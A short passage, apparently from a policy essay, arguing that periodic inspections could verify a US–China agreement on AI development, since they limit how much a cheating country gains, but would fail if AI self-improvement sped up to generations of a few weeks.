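Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation immediately. If a country gained one month of progress for each month it cheated, an inspection every three months would limit the gain to about three months. China could not close a six-and-a-half-month American lead that way, though the United States could extend its lead to nine and a half months. But if self-improvement accelerated until each new generation of AI took only a few weeks, three months of undetected cheating could be enough to decide the race. An agreement would be much easier to verify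 before self-improvement became that fast.
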